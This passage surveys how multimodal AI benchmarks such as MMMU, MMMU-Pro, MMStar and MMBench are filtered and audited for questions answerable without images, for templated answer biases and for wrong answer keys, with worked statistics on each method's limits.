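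Few MMMU questions are as clearly answerable without their picture as the Nebraska question. *MMEVALPRO* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that 43.08% of ScienceQA items need no image, compared with only 2.97% of MMMU items. Yet OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 46.09% of the paper's MMMU sample correctly without images. Answering the few image-free items correctly and guessing randomly on the rest would give about 28%. The other 18 points must come from informed guesses among the options, or from questions the model had seen in training.

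It is hard to say how much of a model's score without images comes from memorized questions. Sphinx-X-MoE, a vision-language model, scored 43.6% on MMMU without images, while Mixtral, the language model inside it, scored 25.7%. The 2024 study interprets such gains as a sign that benchmark questions leaked into the image training data. But Mixtral's score rose to 35.1% when the prompt included two worked examples, because it refused fewer questions and kept to the answer format. This reduces the gap that leakage might explain from 17.9 points to 8.5.

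### How MMMU's builders collected its items

For *MMMU*, Yue, Ni and colleagues (2023) chose 30 university subjects in which questions commonly come with images, which excluded law and linguistics. More than 50 university students then collected questions from textbooks and online sources, and wrote some themselves. The researchers told the students to prefer questions whose answers appeared separately, such as at the back of the book, to make it less likely that models had already seen a question together with its answer.

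The initial set had about 13,000 questions. Software flagged possible duplicates by looking for shared wording and similar web addresses, and the authors reviewed them. Co-authors then corrected formats and typing errors. Finally, the authors rated each question's difficulty and dropped the "very easy" ones, about 10%. The finished benchmark has 11,550 questions, 94% of them multiple choice.

None of these checks tests whether a question needs its picture. The choice of subjects was meant to make that likely, but it doesn't ensure it for every question. One MMMU item shows a cartoon in which a standing figure represents the Grange, an American farmers' organisation. The question names the Grange and asks which group supported it most, with "Western farmers" among the options, so it can probably be answered without the cartoon.

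MMMU's builders ran language models without the images as a baseline. GPT-4 scored 34.9% on the 900 validation questions, 13 points above guessing. Yuan and colleagues found that by 2026, five newer models averaged 51.2% on MMMU from text alone.

### MMMU-Pro's filter

MMMU-Pro is the same group's repair of its own benchmark. The procedure has five steps:

1. Four open language models (Llama-3-70B, Qwen2-72B, Yi-1.5-34B and Mixtral-8×22B) answer every MMMU question without the image. They have to pick an answer even when they object that they need the picture.
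2. Each model tries each question ten times. It counts as able to answer the question if it is right more than five times.
3. The builders drop a question if at least three of the four models can answer it.
4. They draw 1,800 of the remaining questions at random, 60 per subject.
5. Experts raise the number of options from four to ten. GPT-4o writes candidates, Claude 3.5 screens them, and people review the result in two rounds. The experts also remove 70 questions that have no clear connection to their image or don't make sense, which leaves 1,730.

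Each model answers ten times because a single lucky guess looks the same as knowledge. A model that guesses at random each time is right at least six times in ten on only 2% of four-option questions, and at least three of four such models manage this on about 3 questions in 100,000. The filter therefore rarely removes a sound question by accident, but it can keep questions whose text partly gives away the answer. If each model picks the right option half the time without the picture, twice the chance rate, the question still has about an 85% chance of staying in.

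Step 5 deals with what slips through. According to Yue and colleagues, text-only accuracy fell significantly over the filtering and the added options, a result they show as a chart. They concede that some statistical shortcuts may remain. The scores with images are easier to take apart (in per cent):

| | MMMU, validation set | After the filter, four options | Ten options | Question inside the picture |
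|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.1 | 64.7 | 54.0 | 49.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.3 | 63.7 | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 54.1 | 46.6 | 34.1 | 27.0 |
| Random guessing | 22.1 | 24.9 | 12.8 | 12.4 |

(The last column is a second version of the benchmark, in which annotators photographed or captured the whole question on a screen, so that the model receives no typed text.)

Adding options lowered the models' scores more than the filter did, partly because it left fewer lucky guesses. If a model can answer a share *s* of the questions and guesses the rest at chance level *c*, its accuracy is *s* + (1 − *s*)*c*, so *s* = (accuracy − *c*)/(1 − *c*). For GPT-4o this gives *s* = 53.0% with four options and 47.2% with ten. By this rough estimate, about half of its 10.7-point drop comes from fewer lucky guesses. The other half could mean that the new distracters are more tempting, or that some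 of them are also defensible answers, which the two rounds of review were meant to prevent.

### MMStar and the cost of lucky guesses

MMStar, released with the 2024 study of the six benchmarks, took its items from those benchmarks. Eight language models each answered 22,401 questions without the images, and the builders kept the 11,607 that at most two models got right. Three experts then chose 1,500 that they judged to depend on the picture, with a range of skills and difficulty.

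This rule is much stricter than MMMU-Pro's, and it discards valid items as well as flawed ones. The table gives the chance that each filter removes an item that needs its picture, assuming the models guess independently.

| Rule | Four options | Two options |
|---|---|---|
| MMStar: 3 or more of 8 models right | 32% | 86% |
| MMMU-Pro, each try a fresh guess | 0.003% | 15% |
| MMMU-Pro, each model repeats one guess ten times | 5% | 31% |

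MMStar's filter removed 48% of its candidates, and lucky guesses could account for a large part of that loss. Real models decline some questions, which lowers the number removed by luck, and they have habits in common, so their guesses aren't independent. Even eight models that always made the same guess would remove a quarter of the four-option items. Random loss of sound items would only shrink the benchmark, but the filter removed 86% of the yes/no questions and 32% of the others, which also changed the mix of question types.

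After filtering, 22 language models scored between 7.2% and 26.4% on MMStar without images, against a chance level of 24.6%. The builders take this as proof that the pictures are necessary. The low scores are partly a result of the filtering, because eight of the 22 models did it and an item was kept only if most of them had failed it. The other 14 models, which also scored near or below chance, are better evidence, but they were smaller and presumably knew less. *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence* (2026), which compares filters for questions about traffic videos, avoids the problem by using one model only for scoring and never for filtering.

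The MMStar study also proposes reporting each model's score with images minus its score without them, called the multi-modal gain, as an alternative to deleting items. The high-resolution version of GPT-4V scored 57.1% on MMStar with images and had a gain of 43.6 points. Its score without images was therefore 13.5%, 11 points below guessing, probably because it often declined to answer. A model equally able to use images would have had a smaller gain if it guessed when they were missing. A 2026 audit by Degtiarev and colleagues still found a small text-only signal in MMStar.

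### Rotating the options and adding questions

Benchmarks can also reduce the credit models get for guessing without removing any items. *MMBench* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2023) introduced circular evaluation, which gives credit only if a model picks the right option in every rotation of the answer choices. In the paper's example, the picture shows four apples, and the model gets no credit because it picks "4" in only three of the four rotations. Under this rule, GPT-4V's score fell from 85.1% to 74.3%, and the score of a weaker model, OpenFlamingo v2, fell from 36.7% to 2.6%. The gap between two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 grew from 2.1 points to 4.7.

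Rotating the answer options corrects for lucky guesses and a preference for one letter, but not for knowledge, because a model that knows the capital of Nebraska will pick it wherever it appears in the list. MMBench therefore also has a text-only filter. When more than half of a group of language models answer a question correctly without the image, a person reviews it and decides whether to remove it. This review means that a few lucky guesses add some reading time but don't cause sound questions to be removed. Although rotation lowers scores, it may matter less for comparing models. *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025) found that it left the ranking broadly the same.

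MMEvalPro keeps 2,138 original questions from MMMU, ScienceQA and MathVista (a mathematics benchmark) and adds two to each, one about what the image shows and one about the knowledge involved. Annotators wrote the new questions, and two checkers from outside the annotation team reviewed each set of three. Under the metric Huang and colleagues call Genuine Accuracy, a model scores only if it answers all three correctly. One original item states that two angle bisectors of a triangle meet at a point, gives the third angle as 110°, and asks for the angle at that point. The text contains everything needed to answer it, but the added perception question asks how many triangles the figure contains, which nobody can work out from the text.

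On the original questions, the best language model without images (GPT-4o, 53.0%) trailed the best vision-language model by 14.6 points. Under Genuine Accuracy the gap was 23.1 points (8.1% against 31.2%). Most of this increase comes from adding questions that need the picture, though Huang and colleagues credit the all-three rule. When accuracy is simply averaged over all the questions, the best model without images gets 42.0% and the best with images 64.6%, a gap of 22.6 points. The stricter scoring mainly lowers both scores, and it lowers people's scores too. Graduate students went from 72.7% on the original questions to 62.9% under Genuine Accuracy.

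### Training on the test set

Every filter described so far tests whether a language model can already answer a question without visual input. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, test whether a model could learn to do so. Their main case is VSI-Bench, whose questions cover the sizes, numbers and positions of objects in videos. Software generated the questions from templates, and the answers have patterns. For example, the answer to more than half of the counting questions is "2". In CV-Bench, another templated benchmark, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 depth questions that involve them, while bookcases are the closer object in none of the 42 that involve them.

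A model that has never seen the benchmark doesn't know this, so a plain text-only test misses it. Brown and colleagues use cross-validation instead. They split the test items into five parts and train a language model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions, options and keys of four parts, without images. Then they score it on the fifth, and repeat until every item has had its turn. No item is ever scored by a model that trained on it. Each item gets a bias score, which for multiple choice is the probability that the model gives to the key. For a numerical question it is a measure of how close the model's number came. The averages, in per cent:

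| Benchmark | Before training | After training on the other parts | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU (multiple choice) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

(Brown and colleagues computed the gains before rounding.)

Models can answer some MMMU and VSI-Bench questions without images, but for different reasons. Training barely improved the model's performance on MMMU, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the same questions without images, using knowledge it already had. On VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, the model scored 25.5% before training, close to its score on MMStar, so a text-only test without training would not have separated the two benchmarks. Training then raised its score by 13.6 points on those questions and 5.4 points on MMStar. Detecting both problems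 therefore requires text-only tests with and without training.

The leak can raise scores even when developers don't train on the test answers, because they do train on similar questions, which carry the same patterns. Brown and colleagues trained LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 questions generated from other scenes with the VSI-Bench templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the video, from 36.7% to 57.1%, and by 18.8 points without it, from 25.9% to 44.7%. Someone who saw only the scores with the video would conclude that the model had become much better at judging space.

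They then built VSI-Bench-Debiased by writing rules for each question type, such as dropping a size question when the object is close to the average size for its kind. The rules removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions. The trained model's text-only score fell from 44.7% to 32.0%, while its score with the video fell from 57.1% to 48.7%, so the gap widened from 12.4 points to 16.7. As a control, they removed the same number of questions at random, and the gap stayed at 12.4 points on average. Few builders of filtered benchmarks run this control. Without it, a lower score is weak evidence that the filter worked, because the remaining questions may just be harder.

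The gap widened a lot for only two of the models tested, the two that had scored highest without the video. An automatic version of the pruning widened the gap to between 14.1 and 14.7 points, less than the handwritten rules did. The handwritten rules also removed 85.7% of the medium questions about relative direction and 2.3% of the easy ones, so the new set tests a different mix of skills. Brown and colleagues therefore offer it as a separate test and advise against replacing the old set with it. On MMMU, where there was little to learn, pruning did no better than random removal.

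### When one image of several is enough

A text-only test will not catch multi-image items that a model can answer from one image while ignoring the rest. In November 2026 *ASTERISM* reported an audit of 32,688 multi-image items from 19 public benchmarks. One image was enough to answer 21.2% of them, and the question alone was enough for another 3.0%.

The audit began with four open models that saw one image at a time. It removed the 545 items that all four could answer from the same single image under every rotation of the options. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol then independently answered each remaining item, first from the text alone and then with all the images. Each model compared both of its answers with the key and named the single image that was enough to answer the item, if there was one. A person resolved their disagreements.

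The share of items that could be answered without all their images varied widely between benchmarks. In MaRVL, a benchmark of statements about pairs of photographs, 55.8% of items could be answered from one image or the question alone. In MV-MATH, 16.1% of the multi-image problems could be answered from the question text alone. The audit did not count questions where the task is to find the right page or picture, so these shares are on the low side. It also found that about 6.0% of the items were ambiguous or unanswerable and 2.1% had a wrong answer key or a scoring error.

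To check the verdicts, the researchers tested 23 other models with some of the images greyed out. They define a recovery ratio:

$$\rho=\frac{Acc_{\text{one}}-Acc_{\text{text}}}{Acc_{\text{all}}-Acc_{\text{text}}}$$

$Acc_{\text{text}}$ is accuracy with every image hidden, $Acc_{\text{one}}$ is accuracy with a single image visible, averaged over the choice of image, and $Acc_{\text{all}}$ is accuracy with all images visible. A model that scores 40%, 64% and 70% in the three conditions has a ratio of (64 − 40)/(70 − 40) = 0.8, so a single image provides 80% of the accuracy gain from all the images. The median ratio was 0.78 on items the audit had removed and 0.18 on those it had kept. Because different models produced these figures, the gap reflects more than the auditors' opinion.

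Individual verdicts are less reliable. Two people labelled a sample of 1,000 items. They agreed with the audit 82.6% of the time and with each other 82.3% of the time, so roughly one verdict in six is open to dispute, whether a person or a model gives it. The researchers corrected 569 flawed items instead of discarding them, and wrote 1,406 new ones for existing images, with options that each combine evidence from different pictures. Reviewers who had not seen the answer keys answered 94% of the new items correctly.

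### Asking people what they need to see

All these filters use models to judge whether an item needs its picture. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* used people instead. The researchers drew items from ScienceQA, MMMU and SEED-Bench (a general benchmark) and kept only those that at least two of three people answered correctly when shown the image, question and options. Five people then answered each item from only the image and options, and five others answered it from only the question and options. The researchers counted the partial information as sufficient if at least three of the five answered correctly.

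This gives four labels. An item is redundant if either the image or the text is enough to answer it, visual-dominant if only the image is enough, textual-dominant if only the text is enough, and synergistic if people need both. For example, a map that highlights Wyoming, with a question asking for the capital of Wyoming, is redundant. The final set has 1,000 labelled items per benchmark.

Fleiss' kappa was 0.76 when people saw the whole item, 0.63 when they saw only the text and 0.56 when they saw only the image. People agree less when they see only part of the item, as expected if some are guessing. Five people who choose at random reach a correct majority on about 10% of four-option items and half of two-option items. Some questions labelled solvable from text will therefore have been answered correctly by luck, especially in ScienceQA, where many questions have two options. The researchers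 admit that the labels also depend on what the annotators know.

They used the labels to test their automatic method, SRCoD. It estimates how evidence about the answer is spread between image and text, and combines this estimate with the answers of 14 models that saw the image, the question, both or neither. SRCoD gave the same label as people for 61.3% of the items on average. Comparing only the models' accuracy under the four conditions matched people on 41.5%, and a random label would match on 25%.

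### What survives a text-only filter

A text-only filter keeps the items that language models get wrong without the picture, whether the item needs the picture, is too hard for the models, or has a wrong answer key.

The number of items that survive because they are too hard for the models depends on which models are in the pool. MMMU-Pro used four open models from 2024, and stronger models would answer more of the questions without the images. Brown and colleagues compared three sizes of one vision-language model and found that on MMMU, enlarging the language part raised the score more than adding the images did. On VSI-Bench, text-only scores stayed flat as the models grew. Filters for exam questions therefore go out of date faster than filters for templated questions as language models improve. SRCoD also depends on its pool, though less. If the models read molecular diagrams badly, it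 overestimates how much evidence those items need. With only four or six models in the pool, SRCoD stayed close to its full-pool results, while a rival method that used only the models' answers deteriorated more.

Wrong keys are the more serious objection, since they slip through this filter much as they did through the difficulty filter of Humanity's Last Exam. Let *w* be the share of wrong keys before filtering, and let the filter remove a share $r_s$ of the sound items and $r_w$ of those with a wrong key. The share of wrong keys afterwards is

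$$w'=\frac{w(1-r_w)}{w(1-r_w)+(1-w)(1-r_s)}$$

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, 50 of them with a wrong answer key, and the filter removes 40% of the correctly keyed items and 5% of the wrongly keyed ones. The 5% is about what MMMU-Pro's rule removes when models stick to one random guess. The filter leaves 570 correctly keyed items and an average of 47.5 wrongly keyed ones, so the share of wrong keys rises from 5% to 7.7%. A model that answers everything correctly would then score 92.3% instead of 95%. If the builder runs the filter again with a stronger pool of models, and it removes the same shares, wrong keys make up 11.7% of the remaining items. Updating the filter to keep pace with better models therefore increases the share of wrong keys.

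The correctly keyed items that the filter removed were poor tests of vision, so a builder shouldn't keep them just to lower the share of wrong keys. It is better to check the keys after filtering, when there are 618 items to read instead of 1,000 and about one in 13 has a wrong key instead of one in 20. If the check catches 90% of the wrong keys and the builder drops those items, under 1% of the final set has a wrong key.

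Benchmark builders have checked answer keys unevenly. MMStar's three experts had instructions about visual dependence, range of skills and difficulty. MMMU-Pro's experts reviewed whether each question fitted its image and made sense. Neither description mentions solving the items again to test the keys. Liu and colleagues looked for wrong items in MMBench by sending a question to a person whenever every vision-language model in their pool failed it. This takes little human effort, but it misses a wrong key if even one weak model matches that key by luck, which becomes more likely as the pool grows. The audit behind ASTERISM compared its two models' answers with the key for every item that reached them, and people checked each correction.

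Checking items by hand after filtering can reveal more than wrong answer keys. *MoGround* (2026) contains items that a model should be able to answer from the image alone or the text alone. Two people independently checked 250 of its items that had passed an automatic filter, and they agreed on 236. One checker found two items with the kind of leak the filter was meant to remove, and the other found four. The first checker rejected 16 items in total, so most of the faults that checker found were of kinds the filter was not designed to catch.

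## Re-checking published benchmarks, 2024 to 2026

Most of the benchmarks in wide use came out before their builders had tested them for all the faults described so far, and few builders return to a finished benchmark. Other researchers therefore audit the items after release. Reading everything by hand would be slow, since a handful of popular benchmarks holds tens of thousands of items, so auditors use models to decide which ones people should read. Most audits follow some version of this procedure:

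1. Run a pool of models on every item and save each answer.
2. Flag the items that every model misses, or on which the models agree with one another and contradict the key.
3. Show each flagged item and its key to one or more strong models, and ask whether the item is faulty.
4. Have people decide.

Capable models fail hard items together as well as wrongly keyed ones, which is why the later steps exist.

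### MMGist: from 23,250 items to 7,262

Yuan and colleagues applied the procedure to 18 benchmarks in June 2026, after two filters had removed items for other reasons. Part of their motive was compute time, since running one mid-sized open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on all 18 took 775 GPU hours.

| Stage | Items removed | Items left |
|---|---|---|
| Original pool | | 23,250 |
| Text-only test | 9,465 | 13,785 |
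| Saturation filter | 4,954 | 8,831 |
| Search for faulty items | 1,569 | 7,262 |

For the text-only test, five small models from different companies answered each question eight times without the image. The researchers removed a question if the average accuracy exceeded 50%, or 80% for yes/no questions. With four options, the 50% threshold removes a question that two models always answer correctly and the other three answer at chance, since (1 + 1 + 3 × 0.25)/5 = 55%. If only one model always answered correctly and the other four answered at chance, the average would be 40% and the question would stay.

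Next, 12 models of varying strength each answered every remaining item eight times with the image, and the researchers dropped saturated items (average accuracy above 90%). This removed 74.1% of the remaining items in CountBench, a set of counting questions, and none in ZeroBench, a set of very hard visual puzzles.

The same 12 models' answers, 96 per item, then fed five rules for spotting faults:

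| Rule | An item is suspect if | Possible fault |
|---|---|---|
| All fail | no model ever matches the key | wrong key |
| Stable vote against the key | more than half of the votes go to one answer that isn't the key | wrong key |
| Confusion | the top answer has less than 1.5 times the votes of the second | ambiguous question |
| High disagreement | no answer gets half of the votes, or there are ten or more different answers | ambiguous question |
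| Scorer anomaly | the scoring code finds an answer in fewer than half of the replies | faulty scoring |

These rules flagged 5,477 of the 8,831 items, or 62%, so a flag is weak evidence that an item is faulty. Two of the rules are based only on disagreement between models, and models disagree on many of the items left after the easy ones are removed.

Five strong models then judged each flagged item, given the image, the answer key and the earlier answers. Each labelled the item as having a wrong key, an ambiguous question, a scoring risk or no problem. In a second round, the models were given all five verdicts and voted again. Human experts reviewed the items where at least three models agreed on a fault and confirmed 1,569 as faulty, which is 29% of the flagged items and 18% of all 8,831.

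The second round weakens the vote because a judge who has seen four other verdicts no longer decides independently. A bigger limitation is that the experts read only the items the judges had called faulty. If three judges accepted a wrong answer key, it stayed in the benchmark without human review. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the judges may share blind spots and that other experts might have decided some cases differently.

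Unanimous failure was a poor sign that an item was faulty. All 12 models failed 695 items in the original pool, but people found only 27.8% of these faulty, about 193 items. The rest were just hard. An audit of only those 695 items would also have missed about seven-eighths of the pool's 1,569 faulty items, because at least one model had matched the key at least once on each of the missed items.

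### DatBench: a model as the final judge

DatBench, from January 2026, relies on that signal. *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations* (2026) describes how the DatologyAI team processed 33 datasets with 27 open models of 1 to 10 billion parameters.

The team first removed the answer options from questions that still made sense without them. On AI2D, a set of questions about school science diagrams, the models' average accuracy fell from 77.56% to 40.53%. Without options, a model has to produce the answer and can't reach it by elimination or luck. Some datasets had to keep their options. In MME-RealWorld, a set of high-resolution scenes, the options often show what kind of answer is expected.

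The team then tested the 27 models on the questions without the images. It discarded an open-ended question if even one model answered correctly. Multiple-choice and counting questions had higher thresholds, to allow for lucky guesses. Under these rules, more than 70% of VQA v2 counted as solvable from the text alone.

The team then gave GPT-5.2 every item that all 27 models had failed, along with the answer key, and deleted any that it flagged as ambiguous, wrongly keyed or impossible to read at the given resolution.

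| Dataset | Items | Failed by all 27 models | Deleted on GPT-5.2's verdict | Share of dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MME-RealWorld, video monitoring | 2,694 | 1,555 | 1,342 | 49.8% |
| MME-RealWorld, autonomous driving | 5,004 | 2,560 | 2,198 | 43.9% |
| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 | 855 | 420 | 24.3% |
| ChartQAPro (hard chart questions) | 1,948 | 693 | 335 | 17.2% |
| MMBench | 4,329 | 152 | 107 | 2.5% |
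| VQA v2 | 214,354 | 2,297 | 1,585 | 0.7% |

The paper's headline figure of 42.07% covers the first two datasets and a third, RealWorldQA, combined. The team attributes it mainly to images with too little resolution, but GPT-5.2 gave that label to only 759 of the 2,198 driving items. It called 2,076 ambiguous and 1,723 wrongly keyed, so at least 1,601 must carry both of those labels. An item can be both if it has several defensible answers and the key is none of them, but it would be odd for most items to be like that. Perhaps GPT-5.2 could not find small objects in very large scenes and listed every fault that might explain it.

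These counts don't show how many of the deleted items were sound. The DatologyAI team argues that models are better at checking answers than finding them, but acknowledges that GPT-5.2 may sometimes mistake valid specialist reasoning for an error. The team had far more items than it needed, so it preferred losing good items to keeping flawed ones. That choice is reasonable when building a new benchmark. But the 24.3% is the share of MMMU-Pro that one model rejected under a strict policy, and quoting it as MMMU-Pro's error rate would be a mistake.

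The last step selects items by how well they separate strong models from weak ones, using the point-biserial correlation:

$$r_{pb}=\frac{M_1-M_0}{s}\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

$M_1$ is the average overall score of the models that got the item right, $M_0$ the average for those that got it wrong, $s$ the standard deviation of all the models' scores, and $p$ the share of models that were right. If half the models solve an item, and they average 60% overall while the others average 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the correlation is 0.5. A negative value means that weaker models do better on the item than stronger ones, as happens when the answer key is wrong. For document questions, the 40% of items with the highest correlations accounted for about 90% of the total. The team reserves up to 20% of the final set for items that every model failed and GPT-5.2 approved, because the correlation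 can't rank those.

### LIME, POPE and items that are only easy

*LIME* (Zhu, Zang and colleagues, 2025) applied an earlier form of the procedure to ten benchmarks. It dropped the items that at least six of nine open models got right. GPT-4V reviewed the items that none of the nine got right, and people then screened only those it had accepted. In MMGist, people saw only the items the judges had rejected. LIME therefore lost any sound item that GPT-4V wrongly rejected, while MMGist kept any faulty item that its judges wrongly accepted. Finally, LIME removed items that language models could answer without the image.

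The largest cut was to POPE, from 9,000 questions to 443. POPE asks yes/no questions about whether an object appears in a photograph, to test whether models report things that aren't there. Zhu and colleagues describe 95% of it as noisy or erroneous, but almost 94% was only easy by their definition, and about 1% looked faulty. Their definition of "easy" is also broad enough to include questions that three of nine models fail. Such questions still help to tell models apart, and MMGist's 90% threshold would have kept them.

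The 1% probably underestimates POPE's share of wrong keys. Questions of this kind get their keys from existing annotations of the photographs, and an object counts as absent if no annotator marked it, so a cup half hidden on a shelf can get the key "no". LIME's check would catch this only if all nine models answered "yes". Weak models overlook the same small objects that annotators do, and a single "no" matches the wrong key and keeps the question off the list.

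Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, re-checked their own yes/no questions about objects. They had Claude Opus 5.5 check the items on which at least 27 of 30 models contradicted the answer key, and dropped the 835 it flagged. The models' agreement is hard to interpret here because many of the questions deliberately ask about an object that the scene suggests but doesn't contain, such as a remote control in a living room. If 27 models answer "yes", either the annotators missed a remote control or the models all made the mistake the question is meant to provoke. A judge has to look at the photograph to know which, and a judge that is itself a vision-language model may make the same mistake.

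### Do MMStar's items gain anything from their images?

In October 2026 Degtiarev and colleagues audited MMStar, whose builders had kept only items that most of the language models they tested could not answer from the text alone. The audit reused answers that three models (InternVL3-8B, Ristretto-3B and gpt-5-nano) had already given to the 1,500 four-option items, and added one run without the images.

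For each item, the researchers compared how many of the three models answered correctly with the image and how many did so without it. The two numbers were equal on 303 items (20.2%), so the image did not improve these models' accuracy on those items.

Many such ties are coincidences. If the two runs had nothing to do with each other, the expected share of ties would be

$$\sum_{v}F(v)\,B(v)$$

where $F(v)$ is the share of items with accuracy $v$ when models see the image, and $B(v)$ the same without it. Suppose that with images none, one, two or all three models are right on 15%, 15%, 25% and 45% of items, and without them on 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%. Ties then occur on 0.15 × 0.60 + 0.15 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.45 × 0.05 = 17.5% of items by arithmetic alone. (These shares are invented.)

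Degtiarev and colleagues measured this baseline with a permutation test:

1. They took the text-only results and shuffled them across the 1,500 items, so that each item's result with the image met some other item's result without it.
2. They used the same shuffle for all three models. Each model thus kept its overall text-only accuracy, and models that tend to be right or wrong together still did so.
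3. They counted the ties again, and repeated the whole process 999 times.

The shuffled data had ties on 17.0% of items on average, and no shuffle reached the real data's 20.2%. The p-value is (*g* + 1)/(*N* + 1), where *g* is the number of shuffles with at least as many ties as the real data and *N* is the number of shuffles. Here *g* is 0 and *N* is 999, so the p-value is 1/1000, the lowest possible with that many shuffles. Chance pairing accounts for most of the 20.2%, but the remaining 3.2 points, about 48 items, are a real excess.

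The excess doesn't show that 48 items can be answered from the text. Every model was wrong both times on 164 of the 303 tied items and right both times on only 26. An item that is too hard for these models or has a wrong key produces a tie even if it needs its image. Such items alone would create an excess over the shuffled data, because shuffling separates an item's two failures. The excess was largest in science and technology (7.5 points) and mathematics (6.6), and absent in coarse perception (−1.7). Degtiarev and colleagues think models may be using knowledge in place of the image in the first two categories, but say only a review of the items could confirm this.

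The result also depends on the pool, as they found by leaving out one model at a time:

| Model pool | Items with no gain (%) | After shuffling (%) | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 20.2 | 17.0 | 3.2 |
| Without InternVL3-8B | 27.9 | 24.1 | 3.7 |
| Without Ristretto-3B | 25.5 | 21.9 | 3.6 |
| Without gpt-5-nano | 34.4 | 26.7 | 7.7 |

They call the excess more stable than the raw share because it varies by 4.6 points, compared with 14.2 for the raw share. Relative to its size, though, the excess is less stable, since it more than doubles while the raw share grows by 70%. The most important model here is gpt-5-nano. Without images, 67.5% of its replies contained no readable answer, often because it declined to guess, and declining makes a model look as if it needed the image. The excess is above zero in every pool.

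### When models agree against the key

The same audit also checked for wrong answer keys. On 134 items (8.9%), every model that gave a readable answer chose the same option, which differed from the key. These items were most common in fine-grained perception (14.4%) and coarse perception (11.6%) and least common in mathematics and reasoning (4.4% to 6.8%), so the two checks flag different parts of the benchmark.

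An early version of the code found only 12 such items because, when it could not read a model's answer, it substituted the answer from the key, so the model appeared to agree with the key. This error hid faults that the audit was meant to find, until the researchers noticed and corrected it.

They call the 134 items candidates because models share errors. When two of the three models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 64% to 74% of cases. After shuffling, this fell to 26% or 27%. If all three models missed a sound four-option item and each picked a wrong option at random, all three would agree one time in nine. If instead each pair agreed 70% of the time, all three would agree at least 55% of the time. So three matching votes against the key are much weaker evidence than three independent votes would be.

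There is a complication. "Wrong" here means that the answer differs from the key, so two models that correctly reject a wrong key also count as sharing an error. Some of the 64% to 74% must come from this. To see how much it could matter, say that two of the models both miss 300 items and give the same answer on 210 of them, or 70%. Even if all 134 candidates had wrong keys, removing them would leave the same answer on 76 of 166 items, or 46%. That is still well above 27%, so on these assumptions shared mistakes are real even in the most favourable case for the models. (The 300 is a guess.)

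Shared errors also affect the third step of the procedure. Degtiarev and colleagues cite earlier research showing that models from different companies and of different sizes make correlated errors. The five judges in MMGist came from five companies, which reduces the overlap, but they still provide fewer than five independent judgments. If they misread the same blurred label as the models in the pool, they will confirm the false alarm.

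Degtiarev and colleagues report that another team, using new human labels, found an error rate for MMStar of the same order as their own 8.9%. This gives their estimate some support, but the two teams may have counted different items as errors, so it doesn't show which of the 134 keys are wrong.

The method works less well on yes/no questions, where models can easily agree by chance. The researchers tried it on HallusionBench, whose builders had labelled which of its 951 yes/no items depend on the image. Ranking the items by how much the image improved accuracy reproduced those labels no better than chance, so the researchers limit their claims to four-option items like MMStar's.

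### Following up one system's disagreements

An auditor with a single strong system can skip the vote and read the questions on which that system contradicts the key. Zhang (2026), in *MMLongBench-Doc-V2*, did this for MMLongBench-Doc, a benchmark of 1,082 questions about 135 long PDF documents. Zhang went through questions that a document-reading system had answered confidently and scored zero on, and changed 106 entries. Each change comes with a note, which in nearly every case cites the page or the calculation that settles it:

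- 26 had a wrong answer as the key. One gave the change in Amazon's allowance for returns as 60.3%, when the amount had fallen from 156 to 62, so the change was −60.3%.
- 38 had a faulty or ambiguous question, which Zhang reworded.
- 16 had an incomplete key.
- 14 had the key "Not answerable" although the document contains the answer, and 2 had the opposite fault.
- 10 concerned a document that the builders had distributed under the wrong filename, so that nobody could answer them. Zhang removed these.

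When a document contained none of the things a "how many" question asked about, the key was sometimes "0" and sometimes "Not answerable", even for two questions about the same page. Zhang reviewed all 208 "Not answerable" keys and also accepted "0" or "none" in 14 cases, where the page or picture exists and the thing is verifiably absent from it. One more key passed two rounds of review as such a case, but an automatic check then found an instance of the thing the question asked about.

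This method is efficient but one-sided. If the system gives the same wrong answer as the key, nobody looks at the question, so corrections nearly always raise that system's score. A competitor that answered such a question correctly is still marked wrong. Publishing the evidence for each change, as Zhang did, lets others dispute individual corrections but doesn't reveal errors in the questions that were never inspected.

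The 106 changes amount to 9.8% of the questions. In about 95 other cases, a capable system disagreed with the key, but Zhang could not prove the key wrong and left the question unchanged. If all of these were faulty too, the share would be 18.6%, not counting any faulty questions where the system agreed with the key. Zhang writes that the overall error rate has not been measured and that a random audit would establish it.

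### Models and people as judges

The estimated share of faulty items also depends on who judges them. *On the Limits of Scale* (Saxena, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) examined questions that a smaller model answers correctly and a larger one from the same family gets wrong, to find out how many were real errors by the larger model and how many came from bad items. GPT-5.4 judged 1,300 of these questions and attributed 2.6% of the cases to a wrong answer key or an ambiguous question. Claude Opus 4.6, given the same instructions, did so in 10.5%. Three of the researchers independently judged 127 of the questions, and a majority of them rated 15.7% as bad or ambiguous.

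The two models agreed on 90.8% of the questions, but their Cohen's kappa was only 0.30, because both accepted almost every question and they often differed on which ones were bad. The three people, who also wrote the paper, reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.65. Their 15.7% is based on about 20 questions, so the true figure for that kind of question could well be 10% or 23%.

In DatBench, by contrast, GPT-5.2 judged about half of the MMMU-Pro items it saw to be faulty, and 86% of the driving items. GPT-5.2 and the model in the other audit were given different items and different instructions. One was told to delete anything doubtful, and the other to explain a model's mistake. So "faulty" verdicts from different audits can't be compared unless people have judged a common sample. Human reviewers can also differ in what they call faulty, but they can state a rule, point to the evidence and argue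 about it.

### Why an audit needs a random sample

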